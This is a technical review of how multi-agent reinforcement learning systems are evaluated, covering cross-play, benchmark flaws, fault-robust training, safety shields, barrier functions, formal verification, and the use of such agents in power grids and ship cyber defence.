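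The 2008 results are from small games without neural networks, so we can't use them to choose an algorithm today. But Rudolph and colleagues' much later comparison of policy gradient methods with specialised ones had broadly similar results.

### The Generals.io ladder

Researchers can use a public gaming site to test an agent against a broad range of opponents they didn't choose. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid, see only the cells next to their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's general. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always against the current version of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

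Straka and colleagues then entered one fixed policy, under two account names, on the site's one-on-one ladder for two months. One of its accounts came first in all ten weekly standings, 2.7 to 20.4 rating points ahead of the best other player. The researchers note that these are not ten independent tests, because the ratings build on earlier games.

The individual games are more informative. The agent won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games, but this figure depends on which opponents the site's matchmaker selected. The next table groups the agent's human opponents by rating. It also gives the records against the two highest-rated humans, which cover about three months more.

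| Opponents | Games | Agent's win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% | 85% |
| Rated 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% | 79% |
| Rated 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% | 75% |
| Rated 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% | 51% |

The record against Mithraaaa, whom the site's community regards as its best player ever, is 189–67, a convincing lead. The true advantage over shimatetsu could be slight, as the record is 32–18.

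Straka and colleagues also recalculated every player's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games played in the two months. The agent came first in every calculation, but their confidence in its lead depended on K, a setting that determines how far one game moves a rating. With K at 10, a rating reflects roughly the last 40 games, and they estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that some other player was at least as good as the agent. With K at 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, and the estimate was 25 per cent. The direct records against the best players are better evidence, because a short run of luck can lift one of thousands of players to the top of the ratings.

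Together, these results are strong evidence that the agent beats the best human players in one-on-one games at the site's usual pace of two moves a second. They don't show how exploitable it is, because none of the tests included an opponent trained to beat this policy. Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a weakness, so an obvious one is unlikely, but the agent could still have a hidden one like KataGo's.

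The ladder results also don't show how well the agent plays other forms of the game. Generals.io has team and free-for-all modes, and Straka and colleagues' simulator supports both, but they trained and tested the agent only in one-on-one games.

### Partners from other training runs

In a team, the equivalent risk is a partner with different habits. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Researchers put the results in a table with one row and one column for each run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, from agents that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of mixed teams. A large gap between the average self-play score and the average mixed-team score means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

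Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty of playing with new partners using a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They are rewarded only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. Another pair will probably settle on a different one, so players from separate pairs match only one time in nine on average and score 0.11. Players who haven't trained together do best by choosing the tenth lever, which both can single out because its reward is different, and scoring 0.9.

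A pair that always earns 0.9 has an optimality gap of 10 per cent, while the self-play pair has none. Closing that gap would therefore make the first pair's agents much worse with new partners.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, leads agents to the tenth lever. In every training episode, it randomly relabels the game for each agent in ways that don't affect the rules, such as swapping the names of equally good levers, so the agents can succeed only with conventions that don't depend on the labels. The method requires the designer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable.

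### Hanabi and human conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content. For example, they may agree that pointing out a card means it is safe to play.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several types of two-player agent. They tested the agents with others from the same method and with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: bots trained on games between people, and the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions popular with human players. They scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives, which helps to explain the very low averages.

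| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a larger bonus for random behaviour | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
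| Hybrid of a program and a neural network | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

No team can score more than 25, so the IPPO teams are within about 2 per cent of the optimum in self-play. Yet they score less than 4 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. A near-optimal score in self-play is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will play with a competent partner it hasn't trained with.

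The second row shows that ordinary cross-play can also mislead. A larger bonus for random behaviour almost eliminates the gap between training runs, because the runs arrive at compatible conventions. But people don't use these conventions, and the agents do even worse than plain IPPO agents when paired with bots trained on human games. Off-Belief Learning has agents interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. This helps considerably with those bots, but hardly at all with the Will-Hanabi bot.

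The programs in the next two rows came from a language model that had two hours to write and test a policy as code. For the hybrid, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and rewarded it for agreeing with such a program, written by GPT-6 Astra. The hybrid's score of 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot is an advance, but GPT-6 Astra and the bot had the same written conventions, so the score doesn't show that the hybrid could work out an unknown convention during play.

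Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without the written conventions, which is a better indication of how well it plays with an unfamiliar partner. Even this score may partly reflect prior knowledge, since the models Chirra and colleagues questioned could recall most of the conventions from their training. On two newly designed layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, the language models' programs still worked well with programs from other runs, so memorised solutions probably don't explain all of their success.

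On the game's existing layouts, Claude Fable 5.1's programs did far better with new partners than self-play agents did. In one layout, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172.

### How different a new partner should be

Agents from other training runs are the easiest new partners to obtain, but they share all their code, whereas independent engineers would each write their own. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters, using 22 versions of Other-Play with different network types and settings. Each version was trained with eight seeds on Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, and the 11 that did badly even in self-play were discarded.

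Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so differences in implementation had no clear effect. The result covers one method in one game, and every version came from the same team. It suggests that partners trained from different seeds are a fair substitute for other implementations of the same method, although the Hanabi results show that they are a poor one for partners that learned in another way.

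Wolski and colleagues also note that the 28 pairs formed from eight seeds aren't independent observations. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, and 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of those three. Treating all the pairs as separate evidence would make the average look far more certain than it is, so they used each seed in only one pair per version when they calculated their margins of error.

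Another approach withholds a fixed set of partners during training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a well-known test of this kind. Researchers train a "focal" population in an environment, then place some of its members in scenarios with background players that were absent from training. The score is the focal agents' average return. Most scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) mix familiar and unfamiliar individuals, and the agents get no practice with the unfamiliar ones.

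The test is designed to penalise rigid specialisation. If a population has learned to work with a permanent cook and a permanent waiter, a scenario may pair two cooks. Agents do better if they can see which role is free and take it.

A good Melting Pot score shows that agents can cope with its particular background players. The score ignores those players' returns, so in games with mixed interests a focal agent may score well at their expense. Chirra and colleagues object more generally that hidden partners can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling the partners an agent will meet in use. They therefore tested only with bots based on human play, though these are still not people.

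In some applications, the team keeps changing. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives smart grids as an example of a system whose designer controls only some of the agents. In the paper's setting, every episode draws a new team from a pool of controlled agents and a pool of uncontrolled ones. Tests that draw teams this way represent such a system better than tests with a fixed team, provided the uncontrolled agents resemble the equipment and operators in the real system.

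### Success without looking

Agents may also fail with familiar partners if the situation changes. In the StarCraft battles of the original SMAC benchmark, each map always starts with the same units in the same formation, against the game's built-in opponent, so a team can do well by learning a fixed sequence of moves.

"SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2022) reports that agents trained to see only the number of the current time step still won a meaningful share of battles on many maps in the original benchmark, SMAC. SMACv2 varies unit types and starting positions, so agents have to respond to what they observe.

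This shows that a high win rate on those SMAC maps is weak evidence of coordination among agents with only partial information, the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. It doesn't prove that every successful policy ignored its observations. The same check would be useful elsewhere. If a team of agents wins 95 per cent of its episodes and a team that can't see anything wins 80 per cent, at most a small part of the first team's score can be due to reacting well to what it sees.

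Running more test episodes doesn't help if they all start the same way. Varying the starting conditions solves this within a simulator, but a real system may still differ from the simulator in ways that random starts don't cover.

Researchers still use the original SMAC maps. One of them, corridor, was among the test maps for MAGIC in 2026, and Wang, Li and colleagues adapted SMAC for their changing teams. Such results can show that one method learns a task better than another. But to claim that agents coordinate by observing one another, researchers should use randomised battles.

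### Teams with a failing member

A familiar partner can become a stranger if it breaks down. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train agents to cope with this using a method called MARTA. It adds two components to ordinary training:

- The Switcher decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one.
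- The Adversary then chooses that agent's actions, either at random or to do as much damage as possible.

The Switcher's reward rises as the team's falls, but it loses a fixed amount for each fault it causes. Suppose that penalty is 1. If a fault would reduce the team's return by 3 at a busy junction and by 0.2 on an empty road, the Switcher will cause it only at the junction. The team therefore practises for the most damaging faults, and doesn't become as cautious as it might if something went wrong at every step. In another version, the Switcher has a limited number of faults to use instead of a penalty for each.

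Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to two algorithms, QMIX and VDN, and compared each modified version with the original while agents malfunctioned. They ran the comparison in Traffic Junction, where agents have to cross intersections without colliding; Level-Based Foraging, where agents have to combine their strength to collect food; and Simple Tag, where agents chase a target.

| Task | Base algorithm | Improvement in final return |
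|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | 37.8% |
| Simple Tag | QMIX | 21.4% |
| Level-Based Foraging | QMIX | 44.6% |
| StarCraft, three units | QMIX | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, three units | VDN | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, eight units | QMIX | 9.3% |

The difference between the two StarCraft battles makes sense, because losing one of three units is much worse than losing one of eight. MARTA also reduced collisions in Traffic Junction. In a separate comparison on Simple Tag, a Switcher that learned when to cause faults gave much better results than one that caused them at random.

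The most useful test changed the type of fault after training. When the same agent was always at risk, MARTA performed about as well as EIR, an earlier method for making teams robust. When any agent could fail at any time, unlike in training, MARTA did better in all four environments. This second comparison is more demanding because a team that has learned to work around one unreliable member may have learned little about the others.

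The size of the improvements is uncertain. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and Mguni and colleagues report the best checkpoint, which tends to overstate a method's performance. A modest gain can also look large as a percentage if the original algorithm did very badly. The paper describes its StarCraft test as SMACv2, but the maps it names, 3m and 8m, are fixed battles from the original SMAC, so the agents may not have faced random starting positions.

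Mguni and colleagues prove that MARTA's learning rule converges to a policy that is optimal against the Switcher and the Adversary, but only when it uses tables or simple linear functions, not the neural networks in the experiments. The proof also covers only faults that the Switcher can cause, and the Switcher can disable only one agent at a time. A power cut or a faulty software update could disable several agents at once for the rest of the episode. Engineers who expect such failures need to include them in the test.

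## Safety rules that can be guaranteed without optimality

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every course of events that a model allows. Some proofs are possible even when nobody knows how close the agents are to the optimum, and the most useful of these concern safety. A joint policy is safe under a stated rule if a particular bad event never happens, or happens with at most a given probability. A proof of safety only has to consider what the policy can lead to, without comparing it with every alternative as a proof of optimality must.

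A safe policy may perform very poorly. Delivery robots that never leave their depot never collide, but they deliver nothing. An optimal policy may also be unsafe. Suppose a fast delivery earns a reward of 10 but causes a crash one time in a hundred, and each crash subtracts 100. A slow delivery earns 5 and never causes a crash. Fast deliveries earn 9 on average, so the optimal policy always drives fast and crashes about once in a hundred deliveries. This policy can be optimal because the reward function only penalizes crashes and no constraint forbids them.

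### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could break a stated safety rule. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built shields for a line of cars that follow one another. A simpler case, with one car and a stationary obstacle, shows how to build one. Every second, the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second.

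1. Write a model that lists every state that could follow each state and action. A state here consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The model needs to include what is possible, but not how probable it is.
2. State the rule, which is that the distance must stay above zero.
3. Find the states from which the car can always keep the rule. Start with every state that satisfies the rule now, and delete those in which every action might lead out of the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so repeat until nothing changes. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the obstacle, has not crashed yet, but it needs 25 metres to stop, so this step deletes that state.
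4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The table shows the result for a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from the obstacle.

| Action | Speed after one second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 8 m/s | 31 m | 16 m | Allows it |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | Allows it |
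| Accelerate | 12 m/s | 29 m | 36 m | Blocks it |

The policy chooses only among the allowed actions, so the rule holds however good or bad the policy is, both during and after training.

### One shield for the whole team

A central shield for several agents has to track their joint state. In the cars studied by Brorholt and colleagues, speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, and the rule requires every gap to stay between 0 and 200 metres. If we count speeds in steps of 2 and gaps in whole metres, two cars have about 16 × 16 × 200 = 51,200 joint states. Each further car multiplies this by 3,200, so three cars have about 164 million and ten cars about 6 × 10³².

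Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they reduced the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes. Separate shields for the same task took three seconds. A central shield also requires the cars to communicate while driving.

### Promises in a fixed order

Separate shields take little computation, but they may not exist. Each car sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and in this model a collision brings both cars to an uncontrollable halt. So a car that another car might hit from behind can't guarantee its distance from the car in front.

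Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by letting each agent rely on guarantees about the others. The last car in the line has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without assuming anything, that it never hits the car in front. The shield of the next car can then assume that no car will hit it from behind, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees that other shields already provide, so together they guarantee the rule for the whole line without communication. For the full 200-metre rule, computing one shield took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues used copies of it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

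The other test system was a chemical plant with ten production units, each with its own storage tank. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply the consumers may not run dry. One of those two units can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier can't meet the highest possible demand. All the units therefore guarantee that their tanks won't run dry, although the rule requires this of only two. These shields took less than a second to compute.

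The shields also make training easier. Because no car has to account for the one behind it, the cars can be trained one at a time, from the front of the line to the back. Each agent minimises its own cost, given the policies of the agents it depends on. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. They proved that the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that changing any agent's policy would raise the cost of at least one agent. The theorem assumes that no agents depend on each other in a circle and that each agent's training reaches a unique optimum.

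A Pareto optimal result need not have the lowest total cost. Suppose one agent makes a choice that lowers its own cost by 1 and raises another agent's by 5. Reversing the choice would lower the total by 4 but raise the first agent's cost, so the original outcome can still be Pareto optimal.

The next table shows the best (lowest) score each training method achieved. For the cars, the score is the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, and for the plant it is the price of materials from outside suppliers.

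| Training method | Shields | Cost for ten cars | Cost for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning | Yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| One central policy | Yes | Just under 71,871 | 292 |
| MAPPO | No | 16,854 | 291 |

The central policy for the cars is safe but performs poorly, given that random actions have a cost of 71,871. The best MAPPO policy has the lowest cost because its cars drive very close together and risk crashing. Brorholt and colleagues tried to discourage this with a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe second. They started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to get worse again, so an even heavier penalty would not have helped.

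The difference between 26,435 and 16,854 doesn't measure how much safety adds to the cost, because nobody has computed the lowest cost that a safe policy could achieve. The learning algorithms also differed, and MAPPO ran with its default settings.

### Promises that depend on each other

The fixed order matters because agents can all keep circular promises and still break the rule. Suppose two robots approach a crossing, and each promises to stay out for as long as the other does. If both enter at the same moment, they collide, but neither has broken its promise because the other is no longer staying out.

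Many teams, however, need mutual promises. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes these sound by checking the whole set of promises, called a contract, at once. The method looks for joint states in which each agent can have its own list of allowed actions, such that every combination of actions from these lists keeps all the promises and leads to another such state. If the starting state qualifies, agents that choose from their lists can never break the contract. At the crossing, the check would fail if both robots' lists included "enter", so at least one robot would have to wait.

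Contracts can also allow useful actions that a simpler filter would block. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The team earns most if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. A filter that has to be safe whatever the partner does must forbid both agents from choosing 1, which rules out the best outcome. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

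Adalat and colleagues prepare a library of certified contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm tries different contracts and increasingly favours those that bring the team a higher return. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the rule holds throughout. They prove that the best safe policy remains available if at least one contract in the library permits it, but not that training will find it.

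The method was tested on six tasks. In three of them, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen rule. In one of the three, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Unless a contract commits the door holders to stay on their plates, a safe shield has to keep the runner away from the doors, so the team can never succeed. With the contract, the runner can go through.

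The method makes separate shields less restrictive, and the agents don't need a central controller when they run. But certifying a contract still involves the joint states of the whole team, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. The search can also be long, since the largest tasks required checking up to 12,001 candidate contracts, of which at most 390 passed.

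### Barrier functions

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states. Control engineers often use barrier functions instead, which work with continuous quantities such as position and speed. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the states with h ≥ 0 all satisfy the safety rule. At every moment, the controller must choose an action for which:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly, h is its distance in metres from a forbidden zone, and α(h) = 0.5h. It may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. If the robot needs time to brake, h must also account for its braking distance. The controller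 usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) proves that one barrier function, computed from each agent's neighbourhood, can guarantee safety for a team of any size, provided that the function meets the condition in every neighbourhood that can occur and all agents follow it. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats a team as safe if every agent's immediate neighbourhood is safe.

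Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate such a function with eight simulated agents and tested it with more than 1,000. They report a safety rate of over 80 per cent, which is impressive for so much larger a team. But the theorem guarantees 100 per cent when its conditions hold, so the network evidently doesn't always meet them. They write that verifying the network would be difficult, if not impossible. They also flew six real drones in 32 trials without a collision, although by the rule of three this is consistent with a collision rate as high as about 9 per cent of flights.

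The more recent *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets agents join or leave a network, and tests it on a line of miniature race cars. When an agent joins or leaves, some unsafe behaviour may be unavoidable for a while. The method then guarantees that the system returns to safety, which is weaker than guaranteeing that nothing unsafe ever happens.

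The controller may also have no permitted action. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) explains that the number of conditions grows with the size and density of the team, and that an agent with limited power may be unable to satisfy them all. For example, a robot with two others closing in on it from opposite sides may have to move left to avoid one and right to avoid the other. A shield built by deleting states avoids this within its model, because every state it keeps has at least one allowed action.

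### Checking the trained networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy obeys the rule, without changing the policy. The simplest version checks a single decision, such as whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever move forward, given the largest possible sensor error. A verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's outputs for every possible sensor reading. If no output in that range would make the robot move forward, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the range may be too wide, so the verifier divides the readings into smaller groups and tries again.

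Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that even this one-step problem is NP-hard. A sequence of individually safe decisions may also be unsafe, so a stronger proof has to cover the agents and their environment over many steps. The survey lists multi-agent systems among the open challenges, partly because it is unclear when checking each agent separately is enough.

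Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified networks with memory directly. In their multi-agent test, teams of two and four agents had to reach landmarks, and the method checked whether the first agent would do so over at most nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a rule with no time limit holds.

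Particular cases can still be easy. The method took less than 12 seconds to prove that one single-agent network would keep a pole balanced forever. But it gave no answer within 10,000 seconds for two of the four versions of the rule when tested on another network, which had the same number of memory units in one layer instead of two.

Another approach is to verify a simpler copy of the policy. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to imitate the neural networks that controlled simulated drones. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. A model checker then calculated the probability of a collision for each pair of drones. If these probabilities are correct,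 their sum is an upper bound on the probability of any collision.

| Drones | Pairs | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For five drones, the calculated collision probability was 0.3 per cent per episode, against a limit of 1 per cent, but this doesn't prove that the original networks meet the limit. If a network and its copy disagree on 2.1 per cent of decisions, then over 200 steps the worst-case bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Their evidence that the original networks meet the limit comes from 10,000 simulated episodes, in which drones using those networks collided 0.2 per cent of the time.

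The figures for the pairs are also estimates, because the model of the surrounding drones comes from simulated flights. For seven drones, the figures added up to 0.41 per cent, and Farooq and Iqbal put the largest possible error from the model at 1.68 percentage points. An error that large would bring the total to about 2.1 per cent, more than twice the limit, although they write that it would still be well below the limit. The study is therefore good evidence that collisions are rare in this simulator, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay below 1 per cent.

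### Wrong models and wrong rules

A proof applies only to the system as modelled. The shield in the first example assumes that the car can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 1.5, the car needs 33 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A car that holds its speed at 40 metres, as the shield allows, has 30 metres left one second later and will hit the obstacle. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume the system's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, which is often not the case for real systems.

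Engineers can put the worst plausible conditions into the model. If braking is set to 1.5, the shield would allow the car only to brake at 40 metres, so the extra protection makes the car slower. This is easier than building an accurate simulator, because the shield's model has to cover only what could happen, not how often. But engineers still have to know how bad conditions can get. Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining verification in advance with monitoring during operation, because monitoring can at least reveal that the model no longer fits.

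The rule may also be wrong. The rule for the line of cars mentions only the gaps between them, so it allows all the cars to drive backwards. But people can read a short written rule and notice such an omission, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

### Blocked actions and deadlocks

How much a filter reduces performance depends on its design. Zhang and colleagues varied how quickly their agents could approach the safety boundary. Fewer agents reached their goals under the strictest setting, and safety declined under the loosest, but performance hardly changed across a hundredfold range in between. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a shield that prevented all collisions in its tests while agents still reached most of their targets. These results show that a filter need not reduce performance much,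 but they come from navigation tasks, where agents can often take another route.

Agents that are each safe may block one another. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each waits for the other to move, they never break a rule against collisions, but they stay stuck. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the share of agents that reached their goals fell as the space became more crowded. A competing method, which rewarded agents for reaching their goals, got nearly all of them there but was much less safe. The problem has persisted. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses the GCBF+ controller but leaves obstacles out of its large-team tests because of known deadlocks.

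One solution is to treat a deadlock as another bad event and write a rule against it. "Never collide" allows the robots to wait forever, so a second rule can require them to leave the corridor within 60 seconds. Similarly, an agent that does nothing would break the chemical plant's rule that certain tanks must not run dry. Farooq and Iqbal included deadlocks among the events they checked and calculated a probability of 0.8 per cent for five drones, below the limit of 2 per cent.

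A stricter rule leaves fewer states, and perhaps none, from which the agents can always follow it. The two robots may be unable to guarantee the 60-second limit unless one of them is required to back out. If no shield exists for the rule, the designers learn this from the computation before the agents are installed, and can then add such a requirement or relax the limit.

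## Deciding whether such agents should control critical systems

The case against letting learned teams run power grids, computer networks or roads has three premises:

1. The controller of a critical system needs known limits on its failures.
2. Policies from multi-agent reinforcement learning have no guarantee of optimality.
3. Testing cannot replace such a guarantee.

The conclusion that these policies should not control critical systems doesn't follow from the three premises, because the first is about failures and the other two are about optimality. The argument also needs the assumption that only an optimality guarantee can limit failures. That assumption is false, because a shield can stop even a poor policy from breaking a safety rule.

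### How far the premises hold

The first premise is reasonable, but current controllers don't always meet a strict version of it. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a benchmark for power-grid control, point out that human operators can't find the best way to reconfigure a large grid either. Hand-designed software can also fall short. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) describes SPECIALIST, an algorithm that sets speed limits using a theory of traffic waves. In a field test on a Dutch motorway, it worked on such waves but less well on other kinds of congestion. A fair requirement is that a learned policy's failures be at least as limited and as well understood as those of the controller it would replace. Existing controllers have an advantage here because years of use have shown how they fail.

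The second premise is true of most learned policies, but a suboptimal policy may only cost more money. In the earlier maintenance experiment, the best agents' costs were at most about 6 per cent higher than those of a strong reference policy. An operator could reasonably accept that extra cost if the failures were under control.

The third premise is partly right. Tests can't show that a policy is near-optimal without an upper bound on performance to compare it with, but testers can use the rule of three to bound its failure rate under the tested conditions.

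Test conditions may leave out the events that matter most. If a severe storm has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, ten years of weather records have an 82 per cent chance of containing none. Repeated tests on records without a severe storm don't show how the agents would handle one.

Agents in a learned team can also fail at the same time. Suppose two controllers each fail on one day in 1,000, and either can cover for the other. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if both run the same neural network and receive the same faulty sensor reading, they may fail together one day in 1,000. Sharing one network among all agents is common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, so a backup agent with the same policy may add little protection.

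Attackers are a further problem, because they can search for failures that ordinary tests almost never produce, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did.

These objections do not refute the narrower argument that a policy should not control a critical system if nobody can limit the harm it may do, whether by proof, by testing or by restricting its actions. Whether this rules out a learned team depends on the system.

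### Power grids

Marchesini and colleagues developed MARL2Grid-TR with transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, and built it on simulation software from the French operator RTE. Its three grids have 14, 36 and 118 substations, divided among several agents that act in steps of five simulated minutes. An episode lasts up to four weeks on the two smaller grids and one week on the largest. Lines go out of service for maintenance and, on the two larger grids, because of sudden faults. Any line that stays overloaded for more than three steps disconnects automatically. An episode ends early if the grid can't meet demand or splits into separate parts.

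In one type of task, the agents adjust generators, limit wind and solar output, and charge or discharge batteries. In the other, called topology optimisation, they switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations to reroute power. A substation with seven connected elements already has 63 possible configurations. On the largest grid, one of the eleven agents has 65,706 actions, and the team has about 2 × 10³⁰ joint actions.

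The main measure is survival, the share of an episode during which the grid keeps working. The table shows averages over two years of simulated test data.

| Controller | Topology, 14 substations | Generation, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Rule that reconnects lines | – | 34% |
| MAPPO, several agents | 79% | 58% |
| PPO, one agent that sees everything | 38% | 67% |

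On the large grid, MAPPO doubles the average survival time compared with doing nothing, but only to 58 per cent of a week, or about four days. The average doesn't show how often the grid fails. Every episode could end on the fifth day, or most could last the full week and the rest end almost at once. An operator would need to know what share of episodes end in a blackout.

The strong result for topology optimisation did not carry over to a larger grid with 118 substations, where MAPPO failed to control the topology. Marchesini and colleagues found that actions which relieved lines in one agent's area often overloaded distant lines, a problem that did not arise on the small grid. Early mistakes could also leave the grid unable to recover.

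They also trained agents to keep overloads or power cuts below a set limit. These agents did fairly well at staying within the limits, but the best team survived for only 19 per cent of an episode, about the same as doing nothing. Such a safety score needs careful reading because overloads add up over the episode, so a grid that collapses early has less time to exceed its limit.

In another experiment, agents could act only when a line came close to its capacity. For topology on the small grid, this reduced survival during training to about 20 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for MAPPO agents that could always act. Marchesini and colleagues explain that the restricted agents had fewer chances to practise sequences of coordinated changes. The same kind of rule worked well for generation on the large grid. Using agents only in emergencies changes the task they have to learn, so engineers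 need to test them under that arrangement.

For now, the results justify research and perhaps advice to operators about generation, but not automatic control. The published comparison doesn't include human operators, and there is no upper bound on survival, so some of the simulated failures may have been unavoidable. The benchmark doesn't explicitly require N−1 security, the standard rule that a grid must withstand the loss of any one component. It also leaves out very fast electrical changes and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment. Marchesini and colleagues write that agents trained on the benchmark can't be deployed directly in operational grids.

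### Defending ships and office networks

Cyber defence is a harder test because an opponent causes the failures. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPMSRL, a simulator of the computers that manage a ship's machinery, including its propulsion and chilled-water plants. Computers that monitor and control physical equipment are known as operational technology (OT).

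An attacker infects one device and spreads from there. Two learned defenders can isolate a device, clean it, return it to service or wait. They win if they clear the network within 50 steps, and lose if a critical device becomes infected. Any other episode is a draw. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

Wilson and colleagues report that MAPPO reached an "optimal policy", meaning an average score of 1, after 800,000 training steps. Independent PPO reached 0.966 after a million. The word "optimal" is partly justified because no policy can score more than 1, and an upper bound like this can certify a small optimality gap. But the claim holds only for this score and this attacker, which follows a script with some random choices.

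The defenders depend heavily on alerts. The next table shows what happened when an infection triggered an alert only some of the time. A draw counts as half a win, so different win rates can produce the same average score. The last column gives the win rates possible for each score.

| Chance of an alert | Average score | Possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.546 | 9–55% |
| 50% | 0.791 | 58–79% |
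| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% |
| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% |
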